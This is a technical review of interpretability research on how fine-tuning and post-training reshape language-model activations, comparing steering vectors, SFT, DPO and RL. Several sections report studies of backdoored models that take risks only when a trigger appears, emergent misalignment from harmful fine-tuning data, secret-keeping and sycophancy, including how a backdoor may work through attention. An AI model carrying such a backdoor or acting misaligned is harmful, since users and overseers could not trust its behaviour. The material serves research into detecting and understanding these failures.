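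The vectors were also short. Their lengths started at about 0.5 in most runs and decreased through the layers, whereas the model's activations had lengths of 400 to 1,000 after the first few layers. Even if all 36 vectors in the smaller version pointed the same way, their sum would have a length of at most 18, less than 5% of a typical activation's. But this comparison can be misleading. In the related Qwen2.5 models, a few huge entries account for most of an activation's length, so a short vector could still be large relative to the activation's other entries.

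The result shows that a model can behave much like an assistant without any learned change that depends on the concept. Adding the same vector to every activation leaves the differences between them unchanged at that point. Later layers can respond to the vector differently for different prompts, so concepts could still move closer together there, but the author didn't measure this.

The experiment supports only limited conclusions. The test had 25 tasks, graded by a language model, and the scores didn't always match the author's impression of which vectors worked best. Qwen3-4B-Base may also have seen many assistant conversations in pretraining, in which case the vectors only had to select a familiar format. Although a small change was sufficient, ordinary post-training may make a larger one, and the author suspects that the vectors and post-training work by very different mechanisms.

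### Four constitutions, four sets of beliefs

If post-training merely selected one generic assistant, the moral reasoning in the training examples shouldn't matter much. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tested whether it does. They first trained Mistral 7B on Alpaca to make a model that was helpful but had no safety training. They then trained copies of it according to four constitutions, or lists of principles:

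- the consequentialist one judges actions by their outcomes
- the deontological one is based on duties that hold regardless of outcomes
- the virtue constitution emphasises good character
- the subordinate one tells the model to defer to humans

For each constitution, Del Pinal and colleagues trained one copy of the model on harmful requests of many kinds, one on harassment only and one on illegal activities only. A larger model criticised and rewrote answers to the harmful requests in line with that constitution. Each copy learned from 500 of these rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones, using SFT with LoRA.

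All 12 copies became much safer. On 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, the starting model gave harmful answers 92% of the time. The copies trained on many kinds of harm did so 4 to 16% of the time, and the worst of the narrowly trained copies did so 36% of the time. Training on harassment also reduced harmful answers about chemical and biological weapons from 98% to between 32 and 44%, even though the researchers had removed weapons requests from the harassment examples.

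The results so far are what a single "be good" persona would produce. In a second test, Del Pinal and colleagues looked for differences by showing each copy 360 statements typical of the four outlooks and asking whether it would say them. None of the training examples resembled these questions. The table shows the percentage of answers that agreed with each outlook, with the outlook that matches the constitution in bold.

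| Constitution | Requests in training | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 63 | 61 | 93 | 57 |
| Consequentialist | Many kinds | 13 | **82** | 72 | 43 |
| Consequentialist | Harassment | 32 | **84** | 76 | 38 |
| Deontological | Many kinds | **63** | 16 | 80 | 53 |
| Deontological | Harassment | **96** | 35 | 89 | 53 |
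| Virtue | Many kinds | 69 | 59 | **90** | 45 |
| Virtue | Harassment | 65 | 47 | **95** | 47 |
| Subordinate | Many kinds | 30 | 25 | 42 | **33** |
| Subordinate | Harassment | 79 | 60 | 89 | **68** |

The consequentialist and deontological copies moved in opposite directions. After training on many kinds of harm, agreement with utilitarianism was 82% in one and 16% in the other. With 100 statements about utilitarianism, this gap is far too large to be chance, and a single persona can't explain it.

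To summarise such shifts, Del Pinal and colleagues take the change in agreement with the matching outlook and subtract the average change for the other three. They call the result constitutional voice. For the consequentialist copy trained on many kinds of harm it is

$$21-\frac{-50-21-13.3}{3}\approx 49$$

percentage points. The deontological copy scores 20, though its agreement with deontology didn't change at all. Its score comes entirely from agreeing less with the other outlooks. The virtue copy scores about zero, but it had almost no room to rise, because the starting model already agreed with 93% of the statements about virtue.

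The subordinate result is the weakest. After training on many kinds of harm, this copy agreed less with all four outlooks, including deference. Its voice of 17 points is positive only because its agreement with deference fell the least. The copy mostly hedged, openly disagreeing with deference in only 5% of its answers, but it hardly ever disagreed with the other outlooks either. The version trained on harassment agreed with deference more often than the starting model did (68% against 57%). But this category has only 60 statements, so the rise could be due to chance, and agreement with deontology rose even more.

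The test measures only what the models write, so some of the agreement may reflect learned wording. The copies tend to justify their answers in the language of their constitution. For example, the harassment-trained deontological copy called honesty and justice an "inviolable obligation". Its training had clearly preserved more than a general tendency to be good, but the copy may have acquired either a moral outlook or only a vocabulary.

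### A common component with the differences intact

The ethical personas are evidence against the idea that safety training always produces the same character, because the moral beliefs of the 12 copies diverged. The copies could still share a common component, since all of them had a large drop in harmful answers.

The same can happen in activation space, because a shared feature raises cosines without reducing distances. If the consequentialist and deontological outlooks were represented by opposite vectors of length 1, adding a common component of length 2 at right angles to both would raise their cosine from −1 to 0.6. Someone who looked only at the cosines would conclude that the outlooks had converged. The common component might also go unnoticed if only the model's answers were compared.

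Lu and colleagues compare characters within one model, while Del Pinal and colleagues compare models trained on different examples. Neither study compares ordinary concepts within a model before and after post-training. In each of the 12 copies, training could have added a component unique to that copy to many concepts, and the questionnaire would not have revealed it.

The copies would still be useful for measuring a common component because they all start from the same model. Researchers could measure how training with each constitution changes the activations on a fixed set of prompts, then split these changes into a part common to all four constitutions and a part that varies, as with the differences between framings earlier. They could compare the common part with the model's Assistant Axis to see whether it is a move towards the assistant. They could also measure the common part separately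 for prompts about different concepts to see whether it affects some concepts more than neutral prompts, as a shared feature must. Del Pinal and colleagues have released the training code and estimate that retraining all the models takes only a few hours on one high-end GPU.

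## Fine-tuning that adds the same vector to every input

The learned vectors that made Qwen3-4B-Base behave like an assistant were the same for every token and prompt because the method required it. Ordinary fine-tuning can change activations differently for each input, but on narrow data it often learns something close to a constant offset, a vector added to activations even when the text is unrelated to the training data. Such an offset makes all inputs look more alike by one measure of diversity and doesn't affect the other measures. Its relevance to the convergence of concepts depends on how constant it is and whether broad post-training also produces it.

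### What an offset does to each measure

Take four inputs with the activations $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. Their average pairwise cosine is −0.33. They vary equally along both axes, so their effective rank is 2. If fine-tuning adds $(3,4)$ to each, they become

$$(4,4),\quad(2,4),\quad(3,5),\quad(3,3),$$

and the average cosine jumps to 0.97. Subtracting the new mean, $(3,4)$, gives back the original four vectors, so the centred cosine is still −0.33 and the effective rank is still 2. Concept directions don't change either, and a linear probe needs only a new threshold.

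The outcome is different if the added vector keeps the same direction but varies in length. Suppose the first two inputs receive $(3,4)$ and the last two receive $(6,8)$. The effective rank falls to about 1.3, because the inputs now differ mainly along the added direction. The averages of the two pairs, which used to be equal, now differ by $(3,4)$. If the first pair were neutral prompts and the second pair were prompts about theft, the direction for theft would have gained a component that other concepts could share. A study that finds an offset therefore has to show how much it varies across inputs.

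### How training can produce an offset

A LoRA correction $\Delta W$ multiplies its input and has no constant term, but it can still act like one. Let $x$ be the input to the corrected matrix and $\bar x$ its average over all text. Then

$$\Delta W x=\Delta W\bar x+\Delta W(x-\bar x).$$

The first term is the same for every input. It dominates if the inputs have a large common part and the correction acts mainly on that part. For example, a rank-1 correction adds a fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends on $x$. If this number averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the model adds nearly the same vector for every input.

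Narrow data favour this solution because the training examples all push the activations partly in the same direction, and a shared vector receives the sum of the pushes. Suppose each push has a common part of length 0.1 and a specific part of length 1, whose direction is unrelated to the other examples. Over 10,000 examples, the common parts add up to 1,000, while the specific parts largely cancel and add up to only about 100. So if every answer in the dataset recommends a risky investment, the common push can determine the shared vector's direction even if it is weak in each example.

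### One vector for out-of-context reasoning

In out-of-context reasoning, a model applies what it learned in fine-tuning to questions unlike the fine-tuning data. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* examines four such tasks in Gemma 3 12B:

- The model learns to choose the risky (or the safe) option in various scenarios, and then has to describe its own attitude to risk.
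- It learns to take risks only when a trigger appears in the prompt, and then has to report that it has such a backdoor.
- It learns distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities, and then has to name the city.
- It learns inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name, and then has to describe the function.

LoRA on a single well-chosen layer did at least as well as LoRA on all layers, except on the backdoor task, where every method failed the test questions. Using a single layer also makes it easy to see what fine-tuning adds. The study recorded the vectors the adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In the three tasks shown, nearly all pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value.

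The adapter therefore added vectors along a single line, even to unrelated text. But the absolute value of a cosine doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths or signs, so the adapter could have added a much longer vector to one text than to the other, or added vectors pointing in opposite directions.

A more direct test is to replace the adapter with one fixed vector. Steering with the average of the adapter's own vectors reproduced part of the effect, but less reliably than LoRA. Vectors trained from scratch did better, and matched or beat LoRA on the test questions of every task except the backdoor one. One vector is therefore enough for the whole effect in those tasks, though it was not always added to every input. In the city and function tasks, it was added only at the tokens of the code name. In the risk task, it was added to every prompt, but only at the last token.

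In the backdoor task, later layers can respond differently to the same vector depending on the prompt. With the vector added to the last token of every prompt, the model took risks when the trigger was present and avoided them otherwise, with nearly perfect accuracy on new examples of the training task. Attention may explain this, because it compares a query computed from the last token with keys computed from earlier tokens. The vector could change the query so that it matches the trigger's key, which makes a difference only if the prompt contains the trigger. In a preliminary test, restoring the original queries in all layers disabled the backdoor.

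### Different vectors with the same effect

The study also trained vectors for the same function with five random seeds, and these vectors had low cosine similarity with one another. They were also unlike the obvious candidate, the activation for the real function minus the activation for its code name.

Vectors can differ this much and still do the same thing if later layers use only part of each. For example, the additive formula gives a cosine of only 0.1 for two vectors that share a useful part of length 1 and have unrelated, unused parts of length 3. Nguyen and colleagues computed several vectors for Gemma 3 12B, and one from a much earlier layer worked even though it didn't resemble the others. Unused parts could also explain that result. Low similarity between vectors from separate training runs is therefore weak evidence that the runs learned different things.

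### Traces of the training topic in unrelated text

If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every input, that vector should be detectable even on text unrelated to the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) looked for it in 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty of the models had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on harmful advice, six had been trained to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one had learned a preference for cats from number sequences.

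They ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text, subtracted the original's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the differences separately for each of the first five tokens. They then translated the average differences into words with Patchscope, a method that inserts a vector into a prompt and records which tokens the model predicts next. Between 20 and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning topic. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "high". Steering the models by adding the differences to their activations also made them write text resembling their training data. When steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model trained on false claims about baking wrote something like a cake recipe.

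Minder and colleagues tested how informative the traces were by giving them to an agent based on GPT-5 that had to work out what each model had trained on. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the general objective for 91% of them. An agent without the traces identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

These results show that the average difference contains information about the topic, but not how much the individual differences vary. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring that variation in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 32B models on risky financial advice or insecure code and compared how activations changed on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. Adding the average change on training prompts to the original model's activations on test prompts usually brought them closer to the fine-tuned model's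 activations at the middle layer, but less consistently at the last layer.

The shift in activations varied between prompts. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed each test prompt's shift from the average training shift plus the main directions in which the training shifts varied. The cosine similarity with the true shift kept rising as they added directions, and reached 0.7 to 0.9 with 128 of them. If every prompt had shifted by the same vector, that vector alone would have been enough. Test prompts whose original activations were more similar to those of the training prompts also shifted more like them, especially at the middle layer. Narrow fine-tuning thus seems to add a common vector plus changes that depend on how similar a prompt is to the training data. These changes could affect some concept directions more than others.

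### Why the offset looks like overfitting

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting because all the examples in a narrow dataset have a topic in common. A model can lower its loss by always expecting that topic, which helps on the training data and should hurt elsewhere. To test this, they undid the change along the average difference $\bar\delta$ and left everything else as it was. With $u=\bar\delta/\|\bar\delta\|$, each activation of the fine-tuned model becomes

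$$h_{\text{ft}}-\big((h_{\text{ft}}-h_{\text{orig}})\cdot u\big)\,u,$$

where $h_{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's activation for the same token.

Removing the offset raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested, so the offset helped there. On ordinary pretraining text, removing it lowered the loss in the Qwen and Llama models, as expected if the offset is overfitted. In Gemma 3 1B, removing it raised the loss on pretraining text slightly, about as much as undoing the change along comparison directions did. Fine-tuning had changed Gemma's activations so much that restoring almost any part of them was disruptive.

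If narrow data cause the offset, broader data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues mixed up to 80,000 documents from a general web corpus into a fixed set of 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Adding one general document for every ten fine-tuning documents reduced the traces substantially. With two general documents for every fine-tuning document, text generated by steering with the differences was no longer much closer to the training data than the comparison texts were. The models also learned the false facts less well, particularly Llama 3.2 1B, so part of the reduction may reflect weaker learning.

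Full fine-tuning left slightly stronger traces than LoRA, so the offset is not a side effect of low-rank training. The offset also does not seem to explain all the behaviour. When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary chat data into the harmful advice, the traces became weaker, but the models still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

The mixing experiment supports the idea that narrow data produce a change common to all inputs. It doesn't show that narrow data make concepts more similar, because nobody measured the cosines between concept directions in these models.

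### Directions learned from different harmful datasets

In emergent misalignment, different harmful datasets have similar effects on behaviour. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning on them also produces the same internal direction. For each fine-tuned model, they subtracted the average activation on its aligned answers from the average on its misaligned ones. The resulting directions mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8 across datasets, and removing the direction found in one model also reduced misalignment in models trained on other data. Because both averages come from the same fine-tuned model, the subtraction cancels any vector that fine-tuning added identically to every input, and leaves only the difference between misaligned and aligned answers.

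Their harmful datasets had a similar format, though, with a user asking for advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) added datasets in other formats, including insecure code and harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the datasets as code without changing their content. The table shows the cosines between the resulting directions, averaged over layers.

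| Model | Datasets compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

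The format of the fine-tuning data seems to affect the direction of the added vector more than its harmfulness does. The vector from bad medical advice is closer to the one from odd tastes in music than to the one from the same medical advice written as code. The effect of format may also help explain the independent directions in the forum draft on the geometry of emergent misalignment. But without cosines between repeated runs on one dataset, it is hard to tell how low a cosine must be to indicate a different mechanism.

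Removing directions gives stronger evidence. After training on bad medical advice, Olmo 3.1 32B gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the model's own direction lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. The usual way of removing a direction deletes everything the activations have along it, including what was there before fine-tuning. The insecure-code direction may therefore have overlapped with something that kept the medical model's answers aligned. This is a single test at one layer, but it shows that the convergence among advice datasets doesn't extend to all harmful data.

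A fine-tuned model's behaviour also depends on how the prompt relates to the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activation space. Prompts further away tended to get less harmful answers from the fine-tuned model, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) similarly reports that misalignment spreads more easily to a new subject, such as from medicine to finance, than to a new task, such as from advice to summarising. Fine-tuning could still be adding the same vector to every input in both cases, because the same vector can have different effects on different prompts.

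Even the misaligned behaviour can be fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misaligned models appeared to recover after a few good examples largely because of differences in response length. It also found little evidence of a stable internal signature.

A near-constant offset should leave the original model's concept directions usable. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports such a case in Llama 3.3 70B. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice lowered the model's score on the MASK honesty benchmark from 56% to 46%. Steering with an honesty vector from the original model raised the score to 75% or 79%, depending on the method. The paper concludes that fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction, but successful steering doesn't prove this, as the early persona directions in Olmo 3 showed.

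### From narrow fine-tuning to full post-training

Broad post-training doesn't leave the same kind of trace. Minder and colleagues compared the base and instruct versions of three Qwen and Llama models and found almost nothing in the average differences that was recognisable as chat training. Models adapted to broader domains, such as biomedical images, showed only weak traces. They could still read the narrow topic from the difference between a base model and a narrowly fine-tuned chat model, even though that difference also included all the effects of ordinary post-training.

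Ordinary post-training may still add an offset. Nakamura found that most of the change between base and instruct models lay along one direction, which was the same for harmful and harmless prompts. If the training data is varied, it has no single topic for such a shift to reveal. Also, one study measured the first few tokens of a text, while the other measured the last token of a request.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, tested how much one vector can change how often a model chooses a wrong multiple-choice answer that the prompt hints at, using models from a full post-training pipeline. They measured average last-token activations at layer 12 on prompts without hints, and subtracted the average for the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, from the average for the Tülu 3 SFT model. When they added this vector to the base model, it chose the hinted answer 87% of the time,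 compared with 18% before and 78% for the SFT model. A random vector had no effect. The vector reproduced only part of the SFT model's ability to answer correctly. Without hints, the steered base model answered 40% of the questions correctly, while the SFT model answered 79%.

Tülu's SFT stage also shifted the representations of different kinds of prompt in related but clearly different directions, and the difference affected behaviour. When Gupta and colleagues computed the vector from prompts other than multiple-choice questions, it had a cosine of 0.70 with the first vector, which means that about half of its squared length lay outside the first vector's direction. This second vector led the base model to choose the hinted answer only 28% of the time.

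The change can also vary within a prompt. *Represented but misread* studied models judging whether a person or an AI had written a text. It swapped activations between checkpoints and found that, from the middle layers on, the tokens after the text carried the effect of SFT on the answer, rather than the tokens of the text itself. SFT may still have shifted the activations at every token, but the part of the shift that changed the judgement differed between tokens.

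*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) describes an approximation by Raina and colleagues that gives some theoretical support for the idea that DPO adds a nearly fixed vector to the final activation. The approximation builds on the one-token case described earlier, in which training moves the activation along the difference between two rows of the output matrix. *MetaSteer* notes that this difference changes with every pair of tokens, so a common direction requires a further assumption. For longer answers, the relation is exact only at the first token where the two answers differ. This makes a fixed vector less plausible for varied preference data.

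The available evidence on DPO concerns behaviour. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compares how much personas affect a model's responses before and after each training stage. In Olmo 3, the effects became 1.8 times as large during DPO. Predicting the new effects by multiplying all the old ones by the same factor gave only 27% of the squared error of predicting no change, and 22% in Tülu. DPO therefore seems to have largely amplified existing differences between personas. Adding the same vector to every input would not by itself do this if it shifted all responses equally, because the shift would cancel out of those differences.

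## What SFT, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning each change

The finding that DPO mostly amplifies existing differences between personas fits the common view that SFT builds new representations, while DPO and reinforcement learning (RL) mainly adjust those the model already has. Ordinary pipelines can't test this view, because the later stages start from the model that SFT produced. Several studies from 2026 instead apply different methods to the same starting model, and some also use the same problems. SFT usually changes the model more, but it also tends to use larger training steps and text that another model wrote, and either could explain the difference.

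### Adding features and reweighting them

To compare the methods, it helps to treat an activation as a sum of features:

$$h(x)=\sum_k f_k(x)\,d_k,$$

where $d_k$ is the direction of feature $k$ and $f_k(x)$ is its strength for input $x$. Training can add a feature, turn a feature's direction, or keep the directions and change only the strengths. The last of these is reweighting.

A method can keep all the base model's features and still make concepts more similar by reweighting those features. In the earlier example, doubling the strength of the shared feature raised the cosine between two concepts from 0.2 to 0.5 without adding any features.

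### Putting several models in one feature space

Two sparse autoencoders trained on different models learn different dictionaries, so there is no simple way to match their features. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used a crosscoder instead. This is an autoencoder that reads the activations of several models for the same token and describes them with one list of feature strengths:

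$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i W_e^{(i)}h^{(i)}+b_e\Big),\qquad \hat h^{(i)}=W_d^{(i)}f+b_d^{(i)}.$$

Here $h^{(i)}$ is the activation in model $i$. Each feature has one strength but a separate direction in every model. If $n_{\text{base}}$ and $n_{\text{tuned}}$ are the sizes of a feature's two directions (the sums of their absolute entries), its score is

$$\frac{n_{\text{tuned}}}{n_{\text{base}}+n_{\text{tuned}}}.$$

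A score of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally. A score near 1 means only the tuned model uses it, and a score near 0 means only the base model does. A feature with a score of 0.8 is four times as strong in the tuned model as in the base model, so training could have amplified a feature that already existed.

Training the crosscoder can also make a feature from the base model look new, because the training loss penalises the size of every contribution. In the simplest case, a feature contributes $a$ to a model's activation and the crosscoder reconstructs that contribution as $p$. With the study's penalty weight of 2, training minimises $(a-p)^2+2p$, which gives $p=a-1$. A feature that contributes 1 in the base model and 3 in the tuned model would therefore appear as 0 and 2, with a score of 1 instead of 0.75.

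### SFT and RL on the same mathematics problems

Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on 47,000 mathematics problems, using either SFT or RL. In SFT, the models learned to reproduce correct solutions written by a larger Qwen3 model. In RL, they wrote their own solutions and received a reward for correct final answers. The RL runs used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which has the same group-based scoring as the RL stage of Olmo 3.

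In the middle layer, most features had scores near 0.5 after either method. But SFT also produced many features with scores above 0.8, some close to 1, and other features with scores close to 0, while RL produced few at either extreme. A crosscoder trained on the base, SFT and RL models together gave the same result, as did a repeat with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

The difference wasn't just that SFT taught the models more, because RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark from 40% to 71%, while SFT raised it to 69%. On questions about everyday knowledge, SFT lowered its accuracy from 78% to 30%, while RL lowered it only to 76%. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), which supplied the problems, likewise found that activations shifted less under RL than under SFT, especially on tasks that don't require reasoning.

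The contrast that Shi and colleagues attribute solely to the training method could also come from differences in the learning rate and the source of the solutions. Both methods used the same problems, but the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 50 times as high for SFT. The solutions came from a larger model for one method and from the model itself for the other.

They also report that SFT settles early on a stable set of new features, whereas RL keeps replacing them. They compared the 50 highest-scoring features at successive checkpoints and found large overlaps for SFT but almost none for RL. But they trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, and they note elsewhere that features from separately trained crosscoders don't correspond. Also, when nearly all scores are close to 0.5, tiny changes can replace the whole top 50.

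Shi and colleagues base their case for reweighting on a small set of features, 50 in the 4B model and 16 in the 7B model, that were more active in the RL model on questions that only it answered correctly. Amplifying these features in the base models corrected 13 to 56% of the answers, depending on the benchmark. They conclude that the base models already had the necessary knowledge. That is plausible, but they don't report amplifying random features for comparison. Because the base model had answered all the selected questions wrongly, guessing at random among four options would correct 25% of them.

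### Subspaces for repetition and sycophancy

In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared SFT with DPO by training Llama 3.1 8B to become more or less repetitive and, separately, more or less sycophantic. For each behaviour, they selected the neurons whose activity best predicted it and found the main directions in which that activity varied. They then measured how far the subspace spanned by these directions had moved from the base model's, using the same overlap formula as for successive LoRA updates, in which 1 means the subspaces are identical.

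| Training | Average overlap with the base model | Average angle |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.745 | 25° |
| DPO from the base model | 0.939 | 8° |

DPO after SFT did not restore the original subspace. For repetition, it lowered the overlap with the base model from about 0.70 to 0.60. This drop is larger than it may seem because the comparison uses only 26 neurons. Two random subspaces would already have an overlap of 0.35 if each had nine dimensions, the number needed to cover 90% of the variance in the base model.

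The paper concludes that SFT tends to rewrite the geometry of a behaviour's representation, while reward-based training reweights it. Its controlled runs of reward-based training all use DPO, so the result may not apply to RL. More importantly, DPO hardly changed the behaviour. On the paper's two behaviour scores, the models trained with DPO to be more or less sycophantic differed by only 0.03 and 0.04, compared with 0.44 and 0.32 for SFT. DPO may have preserved the subspace because it had little effect. A fairer test would compare checkpoints at which both methods had changed the behaviour equally.

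### Regions occupied by concepts during RL

A concept's activations can also become more compact, which the angle of the concept's direction doesn't show. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) describe the region these activations occupy by its central axis, its angular spread around that axis, and the range of activation lengths. They tracked 18 concepts, such as units of time and arithmetic operations, during GRPO training of Qwen2.5-1.5B on 500 school mathematics problems. Most of the regions barely changed. The clearest exception was minutes, whose angular spread in layer 27, measured as 1 minus the cosine with the axis, fell from 0.711 to 0.594.

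The spread depends only on the most distant example. In the paper's checks, leaving out the most distant 5% of examples reduced the spread by 17 to 29%, so a few unusual examples could account for the 16% reduction for minutes. The training also had little effect overall, raising accuracy from 51.2% to 53.6%, so large internal changes would have been surprising.

In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues used PPO, an older RL method, to train Qwen2-VL, a model that also processes images. The axes for visual concepts turned by about 13 degrees in the last layer and hardly at all in earlier ones. These axes are averages of raw activations, so a large component shared by all inputs could hide changes in the differences between concepts. The study had no SFT run, so it can't show whether SFT would have changed the regions more.

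### A perpendicular update from DPO

*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the idea that DPO preserves what the model already had. The paper compares several methods of training Qwen3-4B-Instruct with LoRA. For most methods, the training data was the same collection of solutions by a stronger model, but online GRPO used solutions that Qwen wrote during training. The table compares the resulting weight updates and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

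| Method | Cosine with SFT's update | Length relative to SFT's update | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 94.0% |
| SFT | 1 | 1 | 87.6% |
| GRPO on the stronger model's solutions | 0.74 | not given | 87.3% |
| DPO | 0.06 | about 1/13 | 94.2% |
| GRPO on the model's own solutions | 0.03 | about 1/10 | 93.7% |

DPO's update is almost at right angles to SFT's. Nikolich and colleagues also compared the DPO model's activations with those of two of the other tuned models using CKA, which is 1 when two sets of activations match up to rotation and scale. CKA fell to about 0.45 in the last third of the layers, which means that the DPO model and the other two represent the same prompts differently there. They call this a collapse, but it doesn't mean that DPO made the model's representations less diverse.

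The comparison is also between the two tuned models, not with the starting model. If SFT moves the weights 13 units and DPO moves them 1 unit at right angles to that, the tuned models are $\sqrt{13^2+1^2}$, or 13.04, units apart, almost entirely because of SFT. The accuracies also suggest that SFT changed the model more, since the DPO model performs like the starting model and the SFT model doesn't. So a low CKA between the tuned models is compatible with DPO having preserved most of the original representation. Computing CKA between each tuned model and the starting model would test this.

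DPO's update still seems to differ from SFT's in kind. The main direction in which training changed a layer's output had a cosine of 0.99 between two SFT runs with different seeds, but only 0.11 between SFT and DPO. The updates themselves can look unrelated just because the seeds differ, with a cosine between the two SFT runs of only 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest. SFT's learning rate was ten times DPO's, but that can't explain the whole difference, because a tenfold change within SFT left a cosine of about 0.55. The amount of data may also have contributed, since DPO learned from about 1,800 pairs, while the other methods that used the fixed collection had about 75,000 solutions.

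### Whether task, data or metric explains the conflict

The choice of metric explains most of the apparent conflict. Cosine similarity ignores the length of an update, so DPO can move the model in a new direction while keeping it close to its starting point. Differences between tasks explain less, because SFT moves the model further than DPO does on mathematics as well as on repetition and sycophancy.

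The source of the answers is the best-supported explanation for SFT's larger changes. GRPO's update was similar to SFT's when it trained on the stronger model's solutions, but much shorter and almost perpendicular to SFT's when it trained on the model's own. A likely reason is that a model already assigns high probability to its own text. When SFT trains on a token with probability $p$, the push on that token's score is proportional to $1-p$, so it is 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and 0.9 for a token with probability 0.1. GRPO also pushes good answers up and bad ones down, so changes that would affect both in the same way partly cancel. However, the two GRPO runs also differed in learning rate and amount of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the answers' source.

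*GRRR* shows that the difference in size is common in published models. It measures the change in the weights relative to their original size.

| Model | Change during SFT | Change during the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.9% | 0.1% (PPO) |
| Mistral 7B | 3.8% | 0.7% (DPO) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7.3% | 0.2% (DPO) |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 24.8% | 0.2% (DPO and RL together) |

The pattern for Olmo 3 matches that of its directions for distinguishing harmful from harmless content and tests from real use, which rotated during SFT and then stayed almost the same. The order of the stages isn't the only reason for the difference between SFT and RL, because MiMo 7B showed a similar difference when each was applied directly to the base model. RL changed the weights by 0.2% and raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 10% to 50%, while SFT changed the weights by 19% and raised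 the score to 66%.

Two versions of Qwen3 14B, one trained with SFT and the other with GRPO, seem to be an exception, because their updates have a cosine of 0.98. *GRRR* concludes that the method hardly affects the direction of an update when data and compute are the same. But these models come from *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, which found clearly different effects on activations. The GRPO update is also suspiciously large, at 8.25% of the original weights, compared with 0.1 to 0.5% in four of the other five runs that started RL from a base model.

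Subtracting the wrong starting checkpoint could explain both numbers. If both models began from a different checkpoint than the one *GRRR* subtracted, their measured updates would both include the large difference between those checkpoints. If the GRPO update were almost entirely this difference, and the SFT update, at 8.4%, also had a smaller perpendicular part, the cosine between them would be 8.25/8.4, or about 0.98.

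### Why stable singular values allow concepts to move

*GRRR* also examined the singular values of the weight matrices. Any matrix $W$ can be factored as

$$W=U\Sigma V^\top.$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular input directions, and those of $U$ are perpendicular output directions. $W$ maps each input direction to the matching output direction and scales it by the corresponding singular value in $\Sigma$. In all 29 training steps studied, the cosine similarity between the lists of singular values before and after training was at least 0.9999, even when the weights changed by 29%.

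This cosine isn't very sensitive, because the largest values dominate it. In an extreme case, a matrix whose singular values went from 100, 1 and 1 to 100, 1 and 0 would lose a direction completely, but the cosine would still be 0.99995. A stricter check compared each singular value separately. The largest change, averaged over a model's matrices, was 8.6% of the top singular value after the most aggressive SFT and at most 0.04% in the stages after SFT. The singular values are therefore fairly stable, but heavy SFT changes them more than the cosine shows.

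Stable singular values don't imply stable activations. Take a matrix that stretches the first input direction by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, and a version in which training has rotated the inputs by 45 degrees first:

$$W_0=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_1=W_0R=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

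Both matrices have the singular values 3 and 1. If the input directions for theft and deceit are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the original matrix turns them into $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which have a cosine of 0. The new matrix turns them into $(3,-1)/\sqrt2$ and $(3,1)/\sqrt2$, which have a cosine of $(9-1)/10=0.8$. The two concepts have become much more similar without any change in the singular values.

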